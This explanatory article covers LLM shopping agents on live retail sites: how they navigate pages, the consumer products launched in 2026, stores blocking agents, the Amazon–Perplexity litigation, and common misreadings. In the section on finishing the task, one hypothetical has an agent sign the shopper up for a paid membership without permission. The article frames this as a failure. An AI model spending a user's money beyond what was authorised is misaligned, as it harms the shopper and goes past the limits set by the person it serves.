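# LLM shopping agents on live retail websites: serving the shopper's goals and acting safely on real pages

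## What a shopping agent does on a live store

A shopping agent is software built on a large language model (LLM) that searches, compares or buys in an online store for a particular shopper. It works through the same pages a person would use, or through a data connection that the store provides, and it may have access to the shopper's login, delivery address and means of payment. Until recently such agents were mostly research prototypes. In the autumn of 2026 Meta and OpenAI both gave consumers agents that can place real orders, so mistakes that researchers used to study in test software, such as picking the wrong product or pressing the wrong button, can now cost shoppers money.

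It is unclear how many people want agents to shop for them. Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, cites a 693.4% rise in traffic from AI assistants to retail sites during the 2025 holiday season, though the increase means little without the starting level. The article also cites a *Vogue Business* survey in which only 31% of respondents would hand their shopping to an agent, even one that understood their taste and purchase history, and 72% would not share card details.

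### Who the software works for

People use the word "agent" for software that serves retailers, shoppers or researchers. A store assistant is a conversational helper that a retailer runs inside its own store. A well-known example is Amazon's Rufus, introduced in 2024. A customer can ask it which monitors suit photo editing and get an answer with products Amazon sells. A shopping agent works for the buyer and may visit several stores. A simulated shopper, also called a digital twin, is a model that researchers give a person's profile and tell to shop as that person would, usually to predict how real customers will behave. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between agents that assist human users and agents that interact with one another, for instance in simulations of human behaviour.

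Confusing shopping agents with simulated shoppers or store assistants leads to misread test results. If a person habitually buys the first sponsored listing, a simulated shopper that does the same has succeeded, because it is meant to reproduce that person's habits, including the bad ones. A shopping agent that does the same may have bought its user a worse product at a higher price. A store assistant that recommends the sponsored listing may be doing exactly what the retailer built it to do. Who runs the software and whose interests count as success are better guides to its role than its abilities, since a store assistant can also fill a cart or place an order.

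### Observing, deciding, acting

The textbook defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an LLM agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary computer code that gives the model information, carries out the actions the model selects, keeps the notes and repeats the cycle until the task ends.

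A shopper might ask for a monitor under $400 with the highest possible resolution. The price limit is a hard requirement, which the purchase must meet. The resolution is a comparative preference, a wish for the most (or least) of something, and an agent can satisfy it only by comparing the alternatives.

The harness opens the store's home page and turns it into an observation, the version of the page the model receives, which can be simplified page code, a screenshot, or both. The model also receives the shopper's request, the available actions, and a record of the steps so far. It replies with an action, such as typing "4K monitor" into the search box. The harness performs this action in a browser, waits for the page to load, and passes the results page back as the next observation. The model might then apply a price filter, open a listing to check the specifications, go to the next page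 of results, or search again with different words.

Suppose the first page of results has a 3840 × 2160 monitor at $329, and elsewhere in the catalogue there is a 5120 × 2880 monitor at $389. The second has 14.7 million pixels against 8.3 million, so it is the one this shopper asked for. But an agent that began by searching for "4K", the trade name for the lower resolution, may never find it, however carefully it reads everything afterwards. Being able to go back matters so much because each turn of the loop starts from what the last one found.

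Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built *LASER*, an early agent designed around that ability. Earlier prompting methods had given the model a worked example in which every step was correct, so it had no pattern to follow once something went wrong. When the researchers reran one such method, ReAct, the agent sometimes opened an unsuitable item and then tried to press a "next page" button that did not exist on item pages. At other times it paged forward until it ran out of steps. LASER sorts the store's pages into a few states, such as search, results and item, and gives the model separate instructions and permitted actions for each. On an item page, the agent can buy the item or go back to the results, but it cannot try to press "next page". LASER also keeps a list of items it has examined and rejected, and picks one of those if it reaches the step limit without a decision.

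Most of LASER's runs took three moves: search, select, buy. Its success rate generally fell as runs grew longer. Three moves may be enough for a request that describes one product in detail. For the monitor, an agent that made only three moves would buy from the first page of results without comparing specifications on any other listing, so it would find the best resolution only by luck or if the search engine ranked it first.

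### Which steps the shopper can take back

The steps between a search and a delivered monitor differ a good deal in what it costs to reverse them.

| Step | What it changes | Can the shopper reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search, filter, sort, open a listing | The page on display | Yes, by going back |
| Choose a size, colour or quantity | The pending selection | Yes, by choosing again |
| Add to cart | The cart in the shopper's account | Yes, but the item stays until someone removes it |
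| Save or edit an address or card | The account, and possibly later orders | Yes, if someone notices |
| Place the order | The shopper's money and obligations | Only on the store's cancellation and return terms |
| Start a subscription or paid membership | Money, repeatedly | By cancelling, though earlier charges may stand |

Searching and filtering carry almost no risk, since even twenty bad searches waste only the shopper's time. Changes to the cart and the account remain after the task ends, so they can cause problems later even though they look almost as harmless. If an agent puts two monitors in the cart to compare them and leaves them there, a shopper who checks out from a phone the next day without looking closely may buy both by accident. If the agent edits the default address, next month's order can go to the wrong house.

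Placing an order and starting a subscription are committing actions because they bind the shopper or take money or effort to undo. Many stores put the button that adds an item to the cart right beside one that orders it immediately with the saved address and card. People tell the two apart by habit, but an agent that clicks the wrong one can skip every remaining chance to check the purchase.

### What a live site adds to a copy

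Researchers often test agents on copies of stores because a copy has a fixed catalogue, so they can work out the right answer in advance. The copy also resets after every run, and nobody is charged for a mistaken order.

On a live site, meaning a real working store, prices and stock change. A $389 monitor may cost $429 by the evening or sell out while the agent is comparing options, so researchers who test two agents a day apart are not really giving them the same task. The store may require a login, a code from the shopper's phone, or proof that the visitor is human. Other customers are buying from the same stock, so a test order for the last monitor can prevent one of them from getting it.

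A purchase can fail at payment even when the agent has chosen the right product and filled in every field correctly. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) tells businesses that they need to avoid blocking agents inadvertently and that their payment and risk systems need to recognise legitimate agent purchases. When those systems make mistakes, they flag genuine orders as fraud and decline or cancel them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026).

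Ma and colleagues tested the same agent, LASER, on a simulated store and a live one. On WebShop, the simulated store, it succeeded on 50.0% of 500 instructions, against 59.6% for human experts. The researchers then ran it unmodified on amazon.com with 100 instructions and graded the results by hand. It succeeded on 62.0%, against 65.0% for people. The live store was, if anything, easier, which they attributed to Amazon's stronger search engine.

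The three-point gap between LASER and people could easily be due to chance, because with 100 trials the agent's underlying success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 52% to 71%. The human figure also came from a 2022 study, and Amazon's catalogue had presumably changed by the time LASER searched it. LASER scored 97.0 on finding the right type of product but 75.0 on choosing options such as size or colour. People showed a similar pattern, scoring 99.0 and 76.3.

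None of the live runs ended in a purchase. Ma and colleagues let the agent take any action on the copy, but on amazon.com they forced it to stop when it decided to buy, because pressing the buy button in a real store can have consequences that are hard to recover from. They suggested that a human might need to verify high-stakes actions first. Stopping the agent was a sensible precaution, since it failed more than a third of the time, but it means that the 62% measures only how well LASER chose products. LASER stopped before it had to deal with delivery options, extras that a store has ticked in advance or the final total.

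### Finishing the task and serving the shopper

Alignment, for a shopping agent, means acting on the shopper's goals within the shopper's limits and permissions. An agent can finish its task without doing this. If it orders the $329 monitor, the store confirms the order, the price is under the limit and a monitor arrives, but the shopper asked for the highest resolution and this monitor doesn't have it. If it chooses the $389 monitor, which is the right one, but also signs the shopper up for a paid membership to get free delivery, it has spent money without the shopper's permission.

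An agent can also serve the shopper well without finishing the task. Suppose tax and delivery bring the $389 monitor to $421, and the agent stops to ask whether the $400 budget was meant to include them. Most shoppers would probably be glad it asked, but a test that counts completed orders would score this as a failure.

The total at checkout is weak evidence of whether the agent has chosen the right items and terms. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) gives the example of a pair of shoes at the correct price in the wrong size. The shopper also has to check the item, the seller and the promised delivery date, ideally before the order is placed, when mistakes can still be fixed by editing the basket.

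### The products in December 2026

Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026 and in the UK in November. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's Muse runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud, with its own browser, and keeps working after the user closes the app. It can fill out forms and use stored passwords and payment methods without seeing them. A separate program called Sentinel checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. Users can restrict a permission to one service, one transaction or a period of time.

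Muse always checks with the user before buying anything. In the UK, GeekRadar reports, it needs separate approval for each purchase, even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a payment method. Some of Meta's partners let customers link their accounts so that Muse can look up a booking or reorder something. With other partners, Muse navigates the retailer's website.

OpenAI's counterpart is Dots, agents with their own cloud computers, according to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026). Since November 13, a Dot has been able to pay through ChatGPT Wallet. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The payment network issues a token in place of the card number, so neither the agent nor the store sees the real one. Constantin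 adds that each approval creates a mandate, the industry's term for a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. OpenAI eventually wants users to approve whole categories of spending in advance, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026).

OpenAI first offered the wallet, which lets a Dot pay for purchases, to Pro subscribers in the US. Dots themselves reached the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on December 2. A Dot can also help a shopper after the sale. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a recently bought television now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

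Perplexity's Comet, first released in 2025, is a web browser with a built-in agent. It runs on the user's own device and can act in stores where the user has already logged in, whereas Muse and Dots work from a computer in the cloud. Google uses its Gemini models in its shopping and search features. Payment is a separate step there too, according to GeekRadar, which reported in late November that Google Search could now read a user's Wallet. Shoppers can't count on any of these agents working in every store. Amazon has been in dispute with both Perplexity and Meta over their agents, and Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) lists it among the stores that keep agents out.

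### Clicking through a store or using a checkout protocol

An agent that clicks through a store opens the cart, fills in the address form, enters a card number and places the order, as a customer would. The store does not have to build anything for the agent, so in principle the method works on any site. But the agent has to interpret each page correctly, and an unexpected pop-up or a redesigned form can cause it to make mistakes.

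A checkout protocol replaces those pages with structured messages, so the agent has no buttons to misread. The agent's software sends the store's server the product, quantity and delivery address. The server returns the shipping choices and a total, and after the shopper approves, the software sends a payment token. The store or its payment provider must already support the protocol, and the agent can still order the wrong product.

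Meta's agent, Muse, can check out in several ways. Stripe, whose Link wallet Muse uses, says the agent can check out instantly at more than a million businesses that accept Link. For other stores, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Albu (2026) reports in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* that Meta has also arranged for Muse to buy through Shop Pay at stores on Shopify's platform. An independent inspection of Muse's code found three checkout paths, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*.

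OpenAI's experience suggests that moving checkout off the store's own pages is harder than it looks. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in the autumn of 2025, soon moved away from it, and by March had introduced a redesigned service for finding and comparing products. OpenAI's *Checkout API reference* now recommends that sellers who build plugins for ChatGPT send customers to the seller's own website to pay. Checkout inside ChatGPT is in beta and available only to a few selected marketplaces.

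## Which stores admit agents and what their pages disclose

An agent can compare only the stores that admit it. If Amazon blocks an agent looking for a monitor under $400, the agent can still report the best one it found elsewhere, but a careful agent would also tell the shopper which stores it couldn't check. Even a store that admits the agent may leave out information it needs, most often the final price.

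### How a store recognises an agent

The simplest way for a store to recognize an agent is for the agent to identify itself. Every browser sends a short text called a user-agent string with each request, normally giving the browser's name and version. A developer can add the agent's name to this string, and the store can then use it to admit or refuse the agent. Stores also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the automated visitors they want to keep out. In November 2025 Amazon added rules against ChatGPT-User, the software that fetches live pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, according to Modern Retail (2025). But such rules are not legally binding and the software can ignore them, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*. The user-agent string is also weak evidence, because any program can send any text.

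An agent that doesn't identify itself may still be recognisable by its behaviour. For instance, it may click a button without first moving the pointer, or fill in a form faster than anyone could type. Stores can also show a robot check, such as a picture puzzle, before they display the page. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that behaviour distinguishes browsing agents from people, but that robot checks do not reliably stop agents. The paper also describes proposals for agents to sign their requests cryptographically. A signature would let the store verify who runs the agent, though the store could still refuse the agent.

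### An agent in the shopper's browser and one in the cloud

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the shopper's own machine. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, described how its assistant finds items on Amazon for a user. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon, so the visit reaches Amazon's servers from the customer's usual device and connection, often with the account already logged in.

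With Muse and Dots, the store instead receives requests from a data centre. These are easier to notice, and a store can block whole ranges of internet addresses owned by cloud companies. The shopper may also have to log in again because the requests appear to come from an unfamiliar device.

### How many stores refuse

Tests on live sites, such as ClawBench, usually give different agents the same tasks, so a failure can reflect either the agent's ability or the site's restrictions. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues, of the company Evolutionairy AI, kept the task fixed and varied the merchant. In a pilot in September and October 2026, they visited sites in up to three ways, which they call profiles.

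| Profile | How it reaches the site | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Declared bot | A simple program that requests pages and names itself and its operator | A crawler that identifies itself |
| Declared headless browser | A browser with no visible window that runs the page's code and gives the same name | A browser agent that does not hide its automation |
| User-present browser | A person's own browser, operated by an AI assistant while the person approves each step, with an ordinary user-agent string | A consumer's browser agent |

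When a site refused one of the declared profiles, the researchers recorded the refusal and did not try to get around it.

The study began with a census of 555 sites, using only the declared profiles. The sites belonged to merchants that two large payment processors had publicly named as clients. Each profile could read about three quarters of the home pages, but neither could read the home page at 105 sites (18.9%). That share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail sites and 43% for travel sites, though only 35 were travel sites.

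The count of 105 sites includes timeouts and connection errors, so not all of those sites were refusing agents. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found that 76 sites (13.7%) returned a robot check, a block page or an error to both profiles, and 119 did so to at least one. They could identify a commercial bot-blocking service at 91 of those 119 sites, and a single service accounted for 61. One supplier's settings may therefore determine whether an agent can enter many stores.

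Some merchants appear to want agents but still keep them out. Twelve sites published llms.txt, a file meant to help language models navigate a site, even though neither declared profile could read the home page. Only 28 of 429 sites published a profile for the Universal Commerce Protocol, a checkout protocol.

The census visited each home page once, from one location in Ontario, using software that no store had any reason to recognise. A well-known agent might be admitted more often. An agent might also pass the home page and then be blocked on the product page, where defences often differ. Three of four large merchants examined more closely refused both declared profiles on the pages with offers, and the user-present browser then opened those pages at all three.

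These results don't show whether declaring an agent led those sites to treat it worse, because the browsers also differed in other ways and the researchers sent no undeclared robot for comparison. Still, they give developers little reason to announce an agent. Amazon and Perplexity went to court over much the same problem.

### Amazon against Perplexity

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. About a year earlier, Perplexity had agreed to Amazon's request to keep its agents out of the store, but it started sending them again with Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Amazon accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and of refusing to stop, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports. The dispute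 centred on the user-agent string. Amazon wanted it to identify the agent, which would also have let Amazon block the agent.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is ongoing. She found that Perplexity's Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and that the law required both. Perplexity objected that any platform could then shut out outside agents regardless of what its users wanted, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect.

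On August 4 a panel of three judges threw out the injunction. The anti-hacking law applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization, and the Supreme Court has interpreted "accesses" to mean entering the system. Writing for the panel, Smith reasoned that the assistant is a tool and not a person, so either the user or Perplexity must be accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers exchange screenshots and instructions with the user's computer, but only the user's browser communicates directly with Amazon's servers. The panel concluded that, on those facts, the user enters Amazon's store.

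The panel was also cautious because the law is mainly a criminal statute, and courts resolve real ambiguities in such laws against liability. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, a customer who told Comet to buy something there might be guilty of helping commit a crime. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress had intended this.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had submitted statements that the assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, which may well be true of any shopping agent. But the judges considered the damage to Amazon's reputation too abstract, partly because the customers had chosen to use the assistant. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

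Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 judges. Based on the example alone, I think its strongest argument concerns a request such as "order paper towels".

In that example, the shopper never picks a store. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports Amazon's argument that Perplexity's software makes the choice, presents the shopper's stored login and clicks through the secured pages, so Perplexity, not the shopper, enters the store. The example fits poorly with the panel's account, in which the user enters Amazon and the assistant helps. The court still rejected Amazon's request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

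The ruling concerns only the preliminary injunction, and the case went back to the lower court. It does not establish a general right to shop by agent. Smith wrote that the panel was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The opinion also does not require Amazon to stop blocking agents by technical means. Its reasoning applies less clearly to cloud agents, because a computer run by the agent's developer contacts the store directly.

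### Amazon shuts out Muse and Shopify lets it in

Amazon was blocking Meta's Muse ten days after losing its request for a rehearing. Bishop (2026) reported on September 20, in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency concerns and had first asked Meta to remove Amazon.com from the assistant entirely. Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

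Shopify, whose software runs other merchants' online stores, had already made the opposite choice on September 8, opening its merchants' product catalogue to Muse by default as Meta launched the agent. Each merchant can withdraw its products, or let Muse find them but require customers to pay in the merchant's own store, according to Vaizle's *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts* (2026). Muse can search the catalogue directly instead of navigating each store's pages.

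Amazon earns money from ads shown to people who browse its pages, and it could lose some of that income if agents browse for them. It also has its own store assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which replaced Rufus in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Shopify's merchants have less reason to worry about losing their customers to the agent's developer. When they sell through ChatGPT, they remain the legal seller and keep the customer relationship and data, according to The Paypers' *Shopify launches agentic storefronts across major AI platforms*.

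Amazon publicly bases its case on identification and safety. It compares agents to delivery and travel intermediaries, which tell a business whom they represent and accept its decision on whether to deal with them. Perplexity answers that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. In its appeal, Perplexity also accused Amazon of stifling competition to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

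A store has good reasons to want to know when software is operating a customer's account, since it may need to investigate a strange order or stop a faulty agent from placing many. But asking Meta to remove the store altogether goes much further than asking Muse to identify itself. As long as identifying an agent mainly makes it easier to exclude, developers will be reluctant to do so, and shoppers who prefer an outside agent won't be able to use one at Amazon.

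### When the page does not settle the purchase

An agent that gets into a site may still not find the information it needs there. In one of the pilot's four detailed assessments, an agent had to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. It reached the rate page in a few steps and found a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge. The page had no information about tax, so the agent could not tell whether it was allowed to book. For example, if the rate were $280 and the budget $900, three nights would come to $840 before tax, so a 7% tax would keep the stay just within the budget and an 8% tax would push it over.

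De Valois-Franklin and colleagues call the missing property decision sufficiency. They break the shopper's request into criteria. Their pilot used seven, including the exact item, the total cost and the refund terms. A criterion is determinate if the merchant's published information settles it, indeterminate if the agent has read the page but cannot settle it, and unknown if the agent could not see the evidence. The pages are sufficient only if every criterion is determinate.

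An agent needs an answer on every criterion before it accepts an offer, but it can reject an offer that clearly fails one. The resort stated its cancellation rule exactly, and the rule did not allow the free cancellation that the request demanded, so the agent could reject the resort without working out the tax.

None of the four merchants published enough to confirm a purchase.

| Merchant | Criteria settled | What remained open |
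|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 of 7 | One policy page promised cancellation without penalty within 24 hours; another excluded part of the fare from refunds |
| Resort | 6 of 7 | Tax on the nightly rate |
| Subscription with hardware | 3 of 7 | Among other things, the hardware price, shipping and tax, which were not stated before an order process closed to robots |
| Hotel | 5 of 7 | A nightly fee that the site disclosed for its default dates but not for the requested ones, and the cancellation terms |

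A merchant could fix these mundane omissions by editing a page, but they can be legal. A US rule in force since May 2025 requires sellers of short-term lodging to show the total price, but that total may leave out government charges until just before the customer agrees to pay. Fees disclosed late can lead people to spend more, while they leave an agent with a strict budget without the full price it needs.

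The researchers also gave each merchant a readiness score, based on weighted tests of access, product details, terms, usability and evidence. They couldn't read some pages, so the score leaves out tests without a clear result. It is 100 × *L*/*C*, where *C* is the share of the total weight on tests with a clear result and *L* is the share on tests the merchant passed. Its lower bound is 100 × *L*, as if every unresolved test had failed, and its upper bound is 100 × (*L* + 1 − *C*), as if they had all passed.

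The hotel and the subscription service both scored 50 under a declared profile, but the bounds on their scores were very different. For the subscription service, 90% of the weight had a clear result, so its true score lay between 45 and 55. For the hotel, only 15% of the weight had a clear result because a block hid nearly everything, so its true score could have been anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5.

### The total price at 330 online stores

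The pilot's largest part covered 330 merchants, nearly all of them retailers. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues used fixed rules, with no language model, to check an offer page and the linked policies of each merchant against the same request. The request was for one item, delivered to a New York ZIP code within 10 days and returnable within 14 days, for no more than the displayed price plus 25%.

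The simple declared bot could determine the full total at 18 of the 330 stores. At another 178, it could read enough to establish that the total was missing, because of tax at 137 stores and shipping at 41. The remaining 134 were unresolved, often because the bot could not find or read the relevant page, so they cannot be counted as stores that hid their prices. Of the 196 stores that the rules could classify, about 9% gave a complete total.

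A capable shopping agent would probably do better than 9%, for two reasons. First, the rules did not let the bot look up a tax rate. An agent that knew New York City's sales tax is just under 9% and could see the shipping charge could often tell that the order would stay within a 25% margin. Second, the researchers stopped before the cart and the checkout, where stores normally calculate the total. An agent that may enter the checkout can read the total there, which is $421 for the $389 monitor, and stop before it places the order.

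The rules also made mistakes. When an AI model re-rated 192 of their verdicts on prices, delivery and returns, its ratings matched only 62% of them, and most of the errors made merchants look worse than they were. Correcting the errors would have raised the average score for terms by one to three points, still far below the scores for everything else. Among merchants with enough readable evidence to rank, terms scored a little over 60 out of 100 and everything else scored about 95 or more. Only 115 of the 330 merchants had enough evidence under at least one declared profile.

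De Valois-Franklin and colleagues present this work as a pilot. They chose the weights themselves and have not validated them against real purchases, and they have no evidence yet that missing terms lead to failed orders or disputes. A single AI assistant helped write the criteria and then judged the evidence for the four detailed assessments. Their company has a commercial interest in assessing merchants, and a partner that runs a shopping agent supplied two of the three lists of stores.

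Regardless of the weights used, the detailed assessments found that none of the four merchants provided a signed offer before payment, so the only record of the displayed terms was the agent's own. If the shopper later disputed a refund, that record would show what the agent reported seeing, but it could not prove what the store had displayed.

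## How an agent reads and operates a store page

The harness leaves out most of a store page so that the model can process the rest. The agent's record of what the store displayed can only be as good as this shortened version. An agent can therefore buy the wrong monitor from an honest store, even if its model would have chosen well with the right facts.

### From page code to a click

The store's server sends the browser HTML, which defines the page's text, links and controls, and scripts that change the page while the visitor uses it. The browser runs the scripts and builds the document object model (DOM), a tree of everything on the page at that moment. A product page's tree can have thousands of elements, and most of them, such as menus, adverts and closed pop-ups, have nothing to do with the purchase.

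Many harnesses therefore use the accessibility tree, a shorter version of the page that browsers build for screen readers. *SimGym* (2026) runs agents as simulated shoppers on live storefronts and gives them a tree of headings, buttons, links and forms with an ID for each element. For the $389 monitor, the useful part might be the product's name, the text "$389.00", button 41 ("27 inch"), button 42 ("32 inch") and button 57 ("Add to cart"). The model outputs something like "click 57", and the harness makes the browser click that element. A model that works from a screenshot outputs a position instead, such as 1,130 pixels across and 640 down, and the harness clicks whatever is there.

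A click alone is weak evidence that the action worked. If the store takes two seconds to update the cart and the harness captures the page after one, the model gets the old version. Scripts may also redraw part of the page, so that an element number such as 57 refers to nothing or to a different button. The agent therefore needs to check the result, ideally by opening the cart and reading its contents. SimGym's harness checks for errors, loops and time limits after each step. Those checks can stop a stuck agent, but they can't confirm that the right monitor is in the cart.

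Some agents don't check the page again when their actions fail. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test on live websites, recorded Gemini 3 Flash trying to enter a time on a scheduling site. Its commands kept failing because one field was malformed. Instead of correcting that field, the model changed the element's ID, adding the word "Inner" about 108 times. It did not check the page again before its time ran out.

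### What each version of the page leaves out

| Version | What the model receives | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw page code | Nearly everything the server sent, including hidden text | Which parts a visitor can see, how they look, and anything that scripts add later |
| Accessibility tree | The names and types of controls, with the text around them | Layout, colour, pictures, and the purpose of any control the store forgot to label |
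| Extracted text | The readable words | The controls, and often which price belongs to which product |
| Screenshot | What a visitor sees at that moment | Anything further down the page or inside a closed menu |

A store may show the monitor's old price, $449, crossed out and the current price, $389, in bold. The difference is obvious in a screenshot, but in extracted text the prices may be just two numbers in a row. The page code is more useful for a closed size menu because it usually lists every size, while a screenshot shows only the one the store preselected.

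*DeepShop* (2025), a benchmark for shopping agents, found that agents that read only HTML often missed a product's colour or cues in the layout. Agents also struggled with the dropdowns, sliders and nested menus that stores use for filtering and sorting. An agent that can't sort monitors by resolution has to open many more listings to find the one with the highest resolution.

Adding screenshots to an agent's input does not always help. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, gave their page-clicking agent only the accessibility tree because adding screenshots had lowered scores in earlier tests. In *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen3.8-27B completed 74% to 76% of tasks when it received both page elements and a screenshot, but 48% when it received only screenshots and had to answer with screen positions. This comparison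 doesn't show whether the model misread the screen or read it correctly and clicked in the wrong place.

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* that modern agents can usually read and click, and that the main obstacle is now choosing an action when most of the site is out of view. Some failures could come from either problem. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), which uses self-hosted websites, Claude Opus 5.5 had to publish a page called "my summer vacation", but it concluded that the page did not exist and stopped. A shopping agent would fail similarly if it reported that no monitor under $400 has a higher resolution, when it had either overlooked one or never opened the right list.

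### Ordinary misreadings

An agent can make all of the following mistakes on a page with no dark patterns.

| Misreading | Typical cause | Result for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| List price taken for the payable price | The page has an old price, a member price or a price before tax and delivery | The agent rejects the $389 monitor as costing $449, or treats it as within budget when the total is $421 |
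| Size or model never selected | The store selects a default, or the title gives only one version | The shopper receives a 27-inch screen after asking for 32 inches |
| Wrong quantity | The page responds slowly and the agent clicks again | Two monitors arrive, for $778 before tax |
| Preselected subscription | The observation does not make clear that a box is already ticked | A monthly protection plan comes with the monitor |
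| Third-party seller missed | The seller's name is far from the price, or the harness cut it | The monitor comes with a different warranty or return policy |
| Cart did not update | The store wanted a size first, and the agent missed the error message | The agent reports success with no monitor in the cart |
| Cart already held items | The shopper or an earlier run left something there | The shopper also pays for a forgotten keyboard |

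One particularly well-documented mistake is buying a product without selecting the required option. In *HiPlan* (2025), an agent on the simulated store WebShop had to buy a 6.76-fluid-ounce product, but it skipped the size options and bought the default. Recent prompts for WebShop agents explicitly warn about this. The one in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) states that an option the agent has not clicked is not part of the purchase. The prompt in *Clearing the Fog* (2026) warns of a related mistake. Search results name only the default version, so an agent may reject a listing that also offers the right one. For example, the best monitor under $400 could be the second option on a page whose title describes the first.

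Agents also struggle with quantities, even on simplified pages. In Emelyanov and colleagues' test on mock websites, the best combination of model and harness completed 48 of 66 tasks that mainly involved adding, removing or counting items in a basket, and 26 of 33 that mainly involved a counter, such as one for the number of hotel guests. *CAVEAT* (2026) identified misread or uncertain information as one of three failure modes in 200 shopping runs.

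Leftover cart items are harder to study because researchers normally remove them. ClawBench starts each run with a fresh browser profile, and WebPageBench gives each run its own copy of the site's state. A real shopper's account may already have a half-finished order, several addresses and a subscription discount, so these tests probably understate the errors caused by existing account data.

### Attributes that take effort to read

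An agent can also read every page it opens correctly and still miss an important fact because that fact is on a page it never opened. Each extra listing or specification panel takes time and another call to the model. Wadi and Ma (2026) found in *Shopping by algorithm* that agents skip attributes they need and make worse choices when a store's product attributes take a lot of effort to read and the shopper's goal is vague, according to the summary by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues. Wadi and Ma attribute this to the way the store organises its information.

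A shopper might ask for a monitor that is "good for editing photos". Colour accuracy matters for that, but the store may put it in a closed panel near the bottom of each product page, while the price and star rating appear in the search results. An agent that compares ten monitors only by price and rating avoids opening ten pages but gets no information about colour accuracy. If the shopper had named a minimum colour standard, the agent would at least have had an explicit requirement left to check.

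Even when a request is precise, the agent may not check that a product meets it. *HiPlan* describes WebShop agents that skipped the detailed descriptions and bought products that did not meet stated requirements, such as water resistance. Stores could help by putting important attributes in the search results. Developers could also make the harness block a product from the cart until the agent has recorded evidence for each hard requirement, though this would slow every purchase.

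### How errors compound

A purchase takes many steps, so even a low error rate per step can cause many purchases to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent and it never corrects one, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is *pⁿ*. For 20 steps, that chance is about 82% at 99% per step, 67% at 98% and 36% at 95%. Twenty steps is realistic, since the page-clicking agents that Steiner and colleagues tested took 23 on average.

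But an agent can reverse many errors before it places the order. If it repairs half of its errors, the effective error rate falls from 2% to 1% per step, and the chance of a correct result after 20 steps rises from 67% to 82%. If it repairs three quarters, the chance is about 90%.

A final check helps in a different way, because it can catch a mistake from any earlier step. If an agent reaches the checkout with the right cart in 67 of 100 purchases, a check that detects 80% of the 33 wrong carts would find about 26. If the agent can fix all of those, about 93 orders are correct. If it can only stop and ask the shopper, the number of correct orders stays at 67, but wrong orders fall from 33 to about 7.

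Errors are not fully independent, either. An agent may handle one store's pages perfectly and fail repeatedly on another's, so 67% could be far too low for the first store and far too high for the second. Related errors also weaken the final check, because a model that misread the old price as the current one may do so again when it rereads the same text. A check against new evidence, such as the total at checkout, is more likely to reveal the mistake.

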